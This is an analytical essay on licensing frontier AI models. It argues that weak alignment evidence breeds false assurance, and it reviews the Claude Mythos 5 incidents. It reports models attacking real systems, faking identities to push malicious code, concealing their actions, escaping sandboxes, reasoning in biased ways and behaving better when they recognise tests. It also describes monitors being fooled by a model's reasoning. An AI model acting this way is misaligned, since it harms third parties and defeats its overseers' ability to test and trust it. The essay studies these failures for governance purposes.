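# False assurance from licensing AI models on weak alignment evidence

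## What an AI licence would claim and what the evidence can show

A licence for an AI model is official permission to train or release it, from a body that can refuse. Most proposals for such licences concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Since 2023, researchers have been outlining international versions. They argue that a model built in one country soon has users in many others, and that no country can keep the consequences out by acting alone.

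A licensing body would have to judge, among other things, a model's alignment, meaning the degree to which its aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Evidence on alignment is still weak. A licence, however, is a public approval, and the company that deploys the model, the court that hears a claim about it and the ordinary user will see the approval but very little of what it is based on. If the approval makes them more confident in the model's safety than the evidence supports, the excess confidence is false assurance. The same problem has long existed in aviation, finance, medicine, online privacy and nuclear inspection.

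### Designs for an international licence

Two 2023 papers, with several authors in common, set out the main institutional designs. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) divide the work that international bodies might do among four model institutions: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set safety standards, a partnership to spread access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. They mention licensing only briefly, alongside audits and evaluations, as a way to monitor compliance, and they tentatively assign that task to the standard-setting organisation. They doubt that standards could keep pace with AI and that states would have enough reason to join. They also think adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, although rival powers might share an interest in the safety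 of advanced systems.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed design for an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than firms or models. A country would earn its certificate by meeting international standards of oversight, and its own regulator would then deal with the developers. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exports of specialised chips to those countries. A state might even have to write such bans into its own law before it could be certified. Enforcement would then be the default, and countries would have to coordinate to avoid it rather than to achieve it, as they normally do. The arrangement borrows from the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. It also keeps foreign inspectors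 away from the secrets of frontier laboratories, which is a large part of its appeal to the states that host them.

A certificate given to a country is rather indirect evidence about a model developed there. A buyer can conclude that an international body was satisfied with the country's regulator, and may infer that the regulator was satisfied with the developer. The buyer may well treat the certificate as a single claim about the model.

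The most explicit proposal is *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* by ControlAI, a campaign group, which describes three licences that national regulators would issue. A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training). Cloud providers and data centres above a certain computing speed would need a compute licence, and would have to track hardware and know their customers. Firms building on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the application brings no significant gain in capability. ControlAI says the purpose is to "ensure AI models are safe before, during, and after development". That is a strong claim for any licence, and the evidence ControlAI would require for a training licence is a detailed plan for mitigating risk,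 including procedures for shutting systems down.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals and recommends a treaty that falls between these designs. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable, which is close to a power to refuse permission. The thresholds in the reviewed proposals run from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, so the designers do not yet agree on which models would need permission.

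### What governments have asked for

No international licence for AI models exists. Governments issued a series of appeals and declarations in the autumn of 2026, but none of them would create one.

The President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. By the time the Dutch government released the text the next day, the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. They also asked United Nations member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Nothing in the text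 would let this institution refuse a model. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore were among the signatories. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed, so the signatories did not include the home governments of most frontier developers.

Britain, France and Japan did sign a later text, which Government.nl published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Six other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined them on 9 November. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The French safety group CeSIA said that the text lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The declaration's stated purpose for independent evaluation is to "foster the necessary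 trust among all stakeholders" and enable wider adoption of AI. Trust is a sensible aim if the evaluations deserve it, but a weak evaluation may produce it too.

Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety held by the United Nations and Barbados in Bridgetown, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. The framework would include common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres wanted states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron argued by video that countries should have to agree to the Paris principles to gain access to markets, an idea similar to the trade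 bans of Trager and colleagues. But a call to begin discussions does not establish an institution that grants and withholds permission, and the United States review of AI models before release is one government's own arrangement.

### Showing that a model cannot, and that it will not

If the licensing body existed, a developer applying to it could argue either that its model is unable to do serious harm, or that the model is able to but will not. The first argument is about capability, what a model can do, and the second is about propensity, what a model tends to do in a given situation. Similarly, a driving test is fairly good evidence that a candidate can keep to the speed limit, but much weaker evidence that the candidate will do so on an empty road at night.

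*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure behind arguments that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design simpler proxies for the dangerous tasks, and try hard to get the model to perform the proxies. If the model succeeds, the developer holds it back or deals with the risk. If it fails, the evaluators infer that it lacks the dangerous capability. That inference requires at least three things to be true: the list of threats is complete, any model that could do the dangerous task could also do the proxy, and the evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do.

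Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for human misuse, since evaluators can work with versions of a model that have had no safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. They see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own. Such a model might notice a route to harm that no human thought of, or it might underperform on purpose. If a model could be hiding an ability, the claim that it is incapable of harm depends on a claim about its propensities, namely that it will not deceive its examiners.

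Even without deception, a negative test result is stronger evidence about a model's capabilities than about its propensities. Evaluators looking for a capability can give the model better tools, more attempts and further training, and if a determined effort fails, a casual one in the field will probably fail too. Extra effort can't give the same assurance about propensity, which concerns how the model behaves in the situations it will actually meet. Nobody has a list of those situations, and some will differ from every test in the most important respect, because no one will be watching.

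That difference matters because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. A model with this ability might behave well in a test for the same reason that motorists slow down near a speed camera, and the examiners would then have measured only how it behaves when it recognises a test. This need not involve any plan to deceive. The model might simply have learned in training to behave well in certain kinds of artificial situation.

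It is also becoming harder to argue that frontier models are safe because they are unable to cause harm. The leaders who signed the September call wrote that capable systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. No developer could tell a licensing body that systems like these are unable to do such things. Developers would have to rely instead on alignment evidence, which includes tests, audits, studies of a model's internals and records of its use, to show that the model's propensities are acceptable. Such evidence can fail badly, as when the alignment audit of Claude Mythos 5 missed serious misconduct.

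The evidence for a licence to train is even weaker, because no model exists to examine when the decision is made. Evaluators have to look in existing models for precursors, abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this method. One is that the precursors do come first. Another is that the gap between precursor and danger is wide enough, and testing frequent enough, for evaluators to catch the warning signs in time. They do not think anyone can currently justify either assumption rigorously, and forecasters have no track record to cite.

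A licence would also require evidence that alignment tests are poorly suited to provide. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two views of the burden of proof. The researcher Righetti wants tests so persuasive that a bad result would be conclusive, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil, who have drafted treaty proposals, want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety. Licensing follows the second view, because the applicant has to make the case. But an alignment test is much better at exposing a bad model than at showing that a good one is safe. One serious lapse is enough to expose a bad model, while no number of clean answers can establish how a model will behave in the next situation. In a 2024 passage that Scholefield and colleagues quote, the UK AI Security Institute concluded that evaluations could not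 yet serve as certification, in the sense of confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

### What 3,000 clean trials establish

To illustrate how much clean answers can establish, suppose evaluators run 3,000 independent trials, each representative of how people will use a model, and find no failures.

Let *p* be the true chance of failure on any one use. The chance of 3,000 clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^3000. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives *p* ≈ 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening, which is what statisticians mean by a 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives approximately the same bound. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials do not show that it is.

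If people used the model ten million times a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 10,000 failures daily, and that rate would still be compatible with the test record of no failures. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the evaluators would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

That bound assumes that the trials are independent and representative, and alignment tests may be neither. Evaluators often write a scenario and then vary its wording. If the 3,000 trials are 100 scenarios in thirty versions each, and the model's conduct depends on the scenario, the effective number of trials is nearer 100 and the bound rises to about 3 in 100. Evaluators also invent the scenarios, while deployment can involve long tasks, odd combinations of tools and users with purposes nobody foresaw. Graders may also miss a lapse and record it as a pass.

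Evaluation awareness is a more serious problem than any of these. Suppose the model recognises nine trials in ten as tests and behaves differently in them. Only 300 trials then show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, and the bound becomes 1 in 100, or 100,000 failures a day. If it recognises every trial, the record gives no bound on its behaviour when it believes it is not being tested. Running more trials of the same kind would not help, because the evaluators would still be sampling the wrong behaviour. The statistics cannot reveal this error, since 3,000 clean trials look the same in the report whether or not the model recognised them as tests.

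### What a pass tells the public

A regulator grants or refuses a licence rather than publishing a failure rate, so it matters how strongly a licence indicates that a model is safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers submit 1,000 models, of which 20% are dangerous. The test has a miss rate of 40%, meaning that 40% of the dangerous models pass, and it wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones.

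| | Licensed | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Safe | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| All | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Of the 840 licensed models, 80 are dangerous, or about 9.5%. Before the test, a model picked at random had a 20% chance of being dangerous, so knowing that a model is licensed roughly halves the estimated risk. Still, a customer who takes "licensed" to mean "safe" will be wrong roughly one time in ten. To reduce the share of licensed models that are dangerous to 1%, with everything else unchanged, the regulator would need a test that misses fewer than 4% of dangerous models.

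How much assurance a licence gives also depends on the share of submitted models that are dangerous, which the test cannot measure. If half were dangerous, about 30% of the models licensed using the same test would be dangerous. A licence could therefore become weaker evidence of safety over the years, even if the regulator never changed its procedure, because a larger share of submitted models was dangerous.

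### When licensing does net harm

A poor test can stop some dangerous models, but licensing models based on it may still do harm. Official approval gives deployers, users, regulators and the public a reason to reduce their vigilance, meaning their own checking, monitoring and precautions. If they stayed just as vigilant, a poor test could only help, because the dangerous models it missed would do no more harm than they would have done without a licence.

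The condition under which this reverses the benefit is short enough to derive. Say there are *N* dangerous models, and each does an amount of harm *H* if it is released to a public that has kept its guard up. Without licensing the total harm is *N* × *H*. With licensing, only the share *m* gets through, where *m* is the miss rate, but each of these models now meets a less watchful public and does *k* times as much harm. The total is *m* × *N* × *k* × *H*. Licensing therefore increases harm when

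*m* × *k* > 1.

With a miss rate of 40%, licensing increases total harm once *k* exceeds 2.5. In the illustration, the 200 dangerous models do 200*H* of harm without licensing. With licensing, the 80 that pass do 160*H* if *k* is 2 and 240*H* if *k* is 3. The turning point does not depend on the number of dangerous models, or on the number of safe models wrongly refused, since refusing those loses their benefits but adds no harm. If the test missed only 10% of dangerous models, licensing would reduce total harm until lost vigilance had multiplied the harm from each model that passed by ten. If it missed 90%, an increase of just over a tenth would cancel the benefit of licensing.

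The formula assumes that without licensing, developers would release every model, and that a refused model does no harm. Both assumptions can make licensing look better than it is. Some developers would withhold a dangerous model by choice. If they would withhold 30% of dangerous models without a regulator, but submit all of them once a regulator makes the decision, the turning point drops from 2.5 to 1.75. If they withhold the same models either way, it stays at 2.5. A refused model could still do harm if it leaks, runs inside the company that built it, or appears in a country outside the scheme.

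The formula also treats all dangerous models as equally harmful, which is probably its most generous simplification. A model that is good at recognising tests is likely to be capable in other ways too, so the dangerous models that pass may be the ones that can do the most damage. Suppose 20 of the same 200 dangerous models were ten times as harmful as the others and could pass any test. The test could still miss 80 models in all, leaving the miss rate at 40%, but those 80 would account for 68% of the potential harm, and *k* would only have to exceed about 1.5.

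Whether a *k* of 2.5 is plausible depends on how much harm deployers' caution was preventing before the licence. If their own checks prevented a third of the harm, abandoning them entirely would multiply harm by only 1.5. To reach 2.5 this way alone, the checks must have prevented 60% of the harm and then stopped entirely, which seems a large effect for a licence to have. But caution also includes deciding not to use a model for something important. If a licence persuades hospitals and banks to double their use of a model, and they drop checks that prevented a third of the harm, *k* is 3. The governments and companies that signed the Paris Declaration hope that evaluation will bring wider adoption, so they would count the doubled use as a success.

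Safety-washing and liability shields can add to the harm from lost vigilance. Safety-washing is the presentation of work or results as progress on safety when they show little or none, and a licence that rests on weak tests makes it official. The developer can advertise the pass, which raises *k*, and can spend its effort on passing, which raises *m*. A liability shield is a rule under which approval or compliance bars or weakens claims by people who are harmed. It gives developers less reason to be careful before they apply for a licence, so the number of dangerous models that reach the regulator may rise. If the 200 in the illustration became 300, licensing would do net harm once *k* passed about 1.7.

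None of these effects is inevitable, and *k* can fall below 1. A licence might come with duties to monitor the model and report incidents, and customers might then watch it more closely than they otherwise would. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, asked for something similar in Bridgetown when she said that a government's ability to cut off a model in an emergency has to be a condition of the sale. Barnett and Thiergart would have developers publish every assumption behind their evaluations, with a justification that outside experts review, and would halt development where the justification falls short. They hope that such a list may help against a "false sense of security". A careful reader could at least use it to work out the scope of the certificate, meaning the properties, conditions of use and period that the evidence covers, though it is less certain that customers of a licensed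 model would read it.

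## Claude Mythos 5: an alignment audit that missed serious misconduct

The American developer Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 without needing a regulator's approval. It published a system card, a long report on its pre-release tests, and a licensing body would probably have asked for much the same document. By September the company had concluded that its tests had missed serious misconduct.

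### What Anthropic reported in June

Anthropic (2026) released the model in two configurations. Fable 5 became generally available, with filters called classifiers that block dangerous uses such as cyberattacks. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners.

Anthropic's main alignment finding was that Mythos 5 was "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8, an earlier model, in tests of its behaviour. Anthropic also reported the best score yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. That score measures how well the model resists other people's attempts to hijack it, and is no evidence of what the model does of its own accord. A reader who sees both results in a summary of safety tests could easily count both as evidence of alignment.

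The system card's summary also rated the risk from misalignment. Anthropic first rated it "low" and noted that the general release of Fable 5 had opened new pathways to harm. On 25 June the company corrected the rating to "very low" to match a later section of the card. Both ratings describe the risk of harm, which depends on the model's capabilities and the safeguards around it as well as its propensities. A badly aligned model can therefore pose a low risk if it is weak enough or well enough contained.

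Anthropic had run into the limits of such tests only a few months before. In a risk report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, it wrote that the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use. But IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the company also acknowledged the most concerning behaviour had emerged only later, when its staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic was most worried about long runs on a network, which are hard to test in a day.

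### The July disclosure and the first explanation

According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its models had compromised real computer systems at three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had searched more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar intrusion by its own models.

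The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises had left the connection open. Anthropic regularly runs these exercises before it releases a model, so it may already have had the record of what Mythos 5 did when it wrote the system card.

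Mythos 5 caused the worst of the three incidents. It published malicious software in the public repository from which most Python programs are installed, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies, which examine new packages in isolation. Credentials leaked from one machine, and the model used them to get into a security company's live database.

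In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, the models regularly referred to the internet as a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. If so, the fault lay with whoever had left the test connected to the internet, and there was little reason to revisit the system card.

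### The reversal in September

Anthropic withdrew the explanation on 9 September. Its researchers wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that they should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on what it said it believed. They now found two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm.

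Part of the evidence for biased reasoning comes from a test in which Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output the model had received during the incident, with no other context. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model was therefore able to recognise the evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task stopped it from doing so.

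The researchers also edited what the model saw and restarted it from points in the original run. In one experiment, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model went on with the out-of-bounds action in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs. Telling it unambiguously that it was on the live internet did stop it from uploading the software by the original route. Reminding it that only named systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since.

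These results undermine the July explanation, because a model that attacks only when it believes the target is fake should attack less as that belief weakens. But they do not show that Mythos 5 knew it was doing harm. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and found only weak hints in the model's internal states that it was less sure than it claimed.

On the system card, Anthropic wrote that "our pre-release auditing did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. Earlier tests had caught milder cases of the same trait. Fable 5, for instance, had described price fixing as unethical and then talked itself into doing it in a simulated business. But the audit did not show how far the model would take this habit on a long and difficult task.

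One reason the audit missed the misconduct is that Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Each run in the incidents also involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The company started adapting its evaluations only afterwards, to include runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and settings with several agents.

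Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few exercises that teach a model to respect limits and one without. In one such exercise, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model can earn a reward only by accepting failure. The version trained without the exercises did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic was used to seeing between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and that it probably contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned. A licensing body that relied on the same tests would have had almost no reason to prefer the safer version.

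### Rerunning the exercise in a simulation

Four incidents, counting one that Anthropic found in August, are too few to show how common such conduct is, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise to get a larger sample. Another AI model plays the network and the outside world, and the only solution lies outside the permitted scope. The researchers counted the runs in which a model did at least one severely harmful thing, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1.

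Anthropic warns against treating these as rates for ordinary use. The AI model that runs the simulation tries to draw out bad behaviour, which probably pushes the rates up. Nobody knows how often users give a model an impossible task with unclear permissions. The results also depend on the details of the simulation, so Anthropic has reservations about using the results to rank models precisely.

In every run where a model did severe harm, it had first stated, correctly, that the environment or at least the people in it were fake. A model that breaks things in what it rightly takes to be a game has not necessarily done anything wrong, and it has good reason for that conclusion if there are signs of a simulation, such as messages from supposed humans that read as machine-written. The behaviour is dangerous only if the model would reach the same conclusion about real people. Mythos 5 had already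 done that, so its 82% is worrying. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have no such incident on record, so the same kind of evidence is harder to interpret for them.

### The UK institute's own incident

Two days before Anthropic's July disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. It had been running its own capture-the-flag exercise, 122 times across seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's human maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute has found no resulting harm.

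This time the institute had allowed internet access on purpose, so that the models could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers to test the models at their most capable. In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed, but it behaved the same way in other runs where it had everything it needed.

UK AISI acknowledges that it had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because until then it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. It also acknowledges that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. So one of the best-informed evaluators relaxed a precaution partly because developers had trained their models to behave. No licence was involved, but a licence would encourage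 less expert customers to make the same inference that a model trained to behave needs fewer precautions. The institute also wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The outcome might have been worse if the maintainer had been more willing to trust contributions from AI, and official approval could weaken that kind of caution.

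The institute's incident also qualifies some of Anthropic's reassurances. In September the company wrote that the models in its own four incidents had never tried to conceal what they had done. At the institute, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless when someone publicly challenged the proposed code.

### Two readings in October

Anthropic and the institute investigated the institute's incident separately, though they shared transcripts and discussed their findings, and both published on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). The runs took place on the live internet rather than in a simulation, but the sample was small and the conditions were unusual.

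In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much evidence it would take to make the model stop. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working record with a summary. The researchers edited the summary Mythos 5 would have had just before the attack, adding statements, one at a time, that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. After about four additions, the model said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every observed run, even after 16 additions. Adding a further section explicitly telling it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

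This result may trouble an examiner most, because much alignment testing consists of asking a model what it should do, and Mythos 5 would have answered well. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not check this without details of the training. Five other models they tested also frequently attacked in situations where the models said, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people.

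The institute then built a wider test with 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through it. The table compares its results with those from two of Anthropic's simulations. A sandbox is the sealed environment a model works in.

| Model, oldest first | Severely harmful act (Anthropic) | Attempt to leave the sandbox (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
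|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | not tested |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | not tested |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

In June Anthropic had found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8. In these situations Mythos 5 misbehaved about 1.7 to 7.5 times as often, although Opus 4.8 often ran out of working memory in the institute's test and might otherwise have misbehaved more. The June comparison may have been accurate for the situations Anthropic tested, but it did not hold in those it left out.

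The newer models clearly did better than Mythos 5, but whether they also did better than the models before Mythos 5 depends on the column. In the first, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have higher rates than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, though Anthropic advises against such fine rankings. The columns also count different things, since Anthropic's first measure includes faking an identity, while the institute's figures cover only the final stage of an attack. A developer could truthfully tell a licensing body either that Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in a third of runs or that it did so in fewer than one in a hundred.

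XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the two organisations as disagreeing over whether the newer models did better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. This slightly overstates the institute's position. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit alignment for the improvement, because awareness rose substantially at the same time, but they do not conclude that awareness explains it.

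Anthropic has some separate evidence for its view. It took a partly trained Mythos 5 and finished the training with a wider range of exercises in respecting limits. This version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But that score also comes from simulated scenarios, so the experiment does not rule out that some of the extra training taught the model to spot an alignment test.

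### Why a lower rate is ambiguous

Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its test runs as alignment tests. Let *t* be its rate of misconduct when it recognises the test, and *u* its rate when it does not. Evaluators then measure

*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

The public mostly needs to know *u*, and evaluators can't observe it separately unless they can tell which runs the model recognised.

This hardly matters for Mythos 5. It raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, so the 60% that the institute measured is probably close to *u* for that set of scenarios. But if a successor with the same *u* of 60% recognised 98% of the tests and behaved perfectly whenever it did, evaluators would measure a misconduct rate of only 1.2%. They would get nearly the same result for a model that had really improved and misbehaved 1% of the time whether or not it noticed the test.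 The institute measured 1% for Opus 5. Nothing suggests that Opus 5 is as bad as the hypothetical successor, but the measured rate alone does not rule that out.

If evaluators looked only at runs in which the model did not recognise the test, they would have just six of the 300 runs left in the imagined case. They would also have to sort the runs by what the model wrote, and a model may not write down everything it notices. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, but the gap is wide enough to make written reasoning a doubtful guide to what a model has recognised.

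A model that suspects an alignment test tends to behave better, but one that believes its surroundings are simulated may behave worse, so Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish between the two beliefs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated, and it attempted the final stage of an attack in 32%. It might do so less often in real use. But the researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because some models also say this in ordinary use, and Mythos 5 said it while targeting a real person.

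That advice is sound, but it adds to the asymmetry between bad results and clean ones. As models got better at recognising tests, clean results would become weaker evidence, and a licensing body might be able to justify refusing a licence far more often than granting one.

### The August risk report as a trial application

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is closer than the system card to what a licensing body would receive, because it argues for a conclusion about the company's models as a whole. The 186-page report assesses three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", though it said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The report covers the period up to 15 July, two weeks before the company disclosed the intrusions.

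Anthropic's risk report has merits as a licence application, because it discloses a good deal that a company might prefer to keep quiet. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, has sections on an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and on a training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. A company whose permission to sell depended on the report might be less forthcoming unless the law required these disclosures.

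Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm "low", but a reader cannot tell from that word how much the assessment depends on good alignment, on safeguards, and on the models' limitations.

Suppose a developer applied for a licence by arguing that its models would not cause catastrophic harm even if they could, and a reviewer agreed that the risk was low, but only because the models were not capable enough to cause it. That finding would become less reliable as soon as the developer trained a stronger model. It would give no reason to expect the next model to be safe with the same monitoring and the same kind of alignment training.

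METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. If the methods would have missed it, Anthropic might have written much the same report about more dangerous models. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

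Anthropic's own work in September shows that the worry is real. The monitoring system described in the risk report uses one AI model to review the activity of others. When the company ran part of that system on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, the share rose to about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A monitor that relies on the model's own account adds little protection beyond the model's alignment, so these two safeguards were less independent than they looked.

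A licensing body could ask outside reviewers to work out how much of a "low" rating depends on alignment, how much on safeguards and how much on limited capability. But it could hardly rely on those reviewers if they needed the applicant's consent to publish.

Such reviewers might conclude both that the risk is probably low and that the evidence for this is poor. A licence would convey only the first conclusion. A hospital or a court would see that an international body had approved the models, and might reasonably assume that somebody had ruled out misalignment.

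### What testing and disclosure achieved

Although the testing failed, the institute and Anthropic deserve some credit for their response. The institute stopped its evaluations and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Anthropic looked for intrusions that nobody outside the company had accused it of, published the worst transcript, and withdrew its more reassuring explanation six weeks after giving it. Its first search missed the fourth incident, so it scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. It also agreed to give METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wide access for its own investigation.

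The discoveries also led to changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending monitoring to most internal use of the company's frontier agents and keeping some high-risk training environments paused until staff could check them. UK AISI now looks for this kind of conduct before release. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new model attempted such attacks more often than two of its predecessors. The test was designed after Anthropic's incident and found the same problem in OpenAI's model within two months.

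Both companies also point out that the tests ran without the usual protections. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, referred to "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use". Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, and it considers such conduct unlikely unless someone has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. This is a strong point for most users but a weaker one for the trusted partners. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Mythos 5 is available by invitation only and lacks the filters built into Fable 5. The conduct also occurred outside hacking exercises. When Anthropic ran its sandbox test on ordinary work such as software and data engineering, Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundary in about 60% of runs.

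The timing is harder to defend because everything that went well happened after June, and the discovery depended on a competitor's disclosure and a network traffic alarm. Testers have since covered the situations that went wrong, but Anthropic thinks other gaps probably remain. An approval issued before release would have relied on the evidence available then.

### What a licence granted in June could truthfully have said

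A body licensing Mythos 5 in June 2026 could not honestly have called the model safe or aligned. It could not have warned of biased reasoning on long tasks either, because Anthropic had not been tracking the problem closely. It would also have had little science to rely on. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* described evaluations for misalignment as "still nascent".

The body could have stated that the model behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 in tests the developer designed and ran, and that those tests did not measure the rate of misconduct in ordinary use. It could have attributed the "very low" rating to Anthropic without endorsing it. It could have treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 separately, since any assurance that depended on the classifiers applied only to Fable 5. It could also have disclosed that a version with more training in respecting limits scored slightly better,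 and that Anthropic chose the other version because its staff found that one more usable.

Most usefully, the licence could have listed the situations Anthropic had tested, including the length of the runs and the tools the model could use. Compiling this list would have required no foresight. A list of omissions would have been less reliable, because nobody had thought of an exercise that looked half real and had no permitted solution. A partner planning to leave Mythos 5 at work overnight with an internet connection could have checked the list and seen that the tests didn't cover that situation. The licensing body could also have added an expiry date, or made permission lapse once the developer gave the model longer tasks or wider access than the list described.

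## TRUSTe privacy seals and safety-washing

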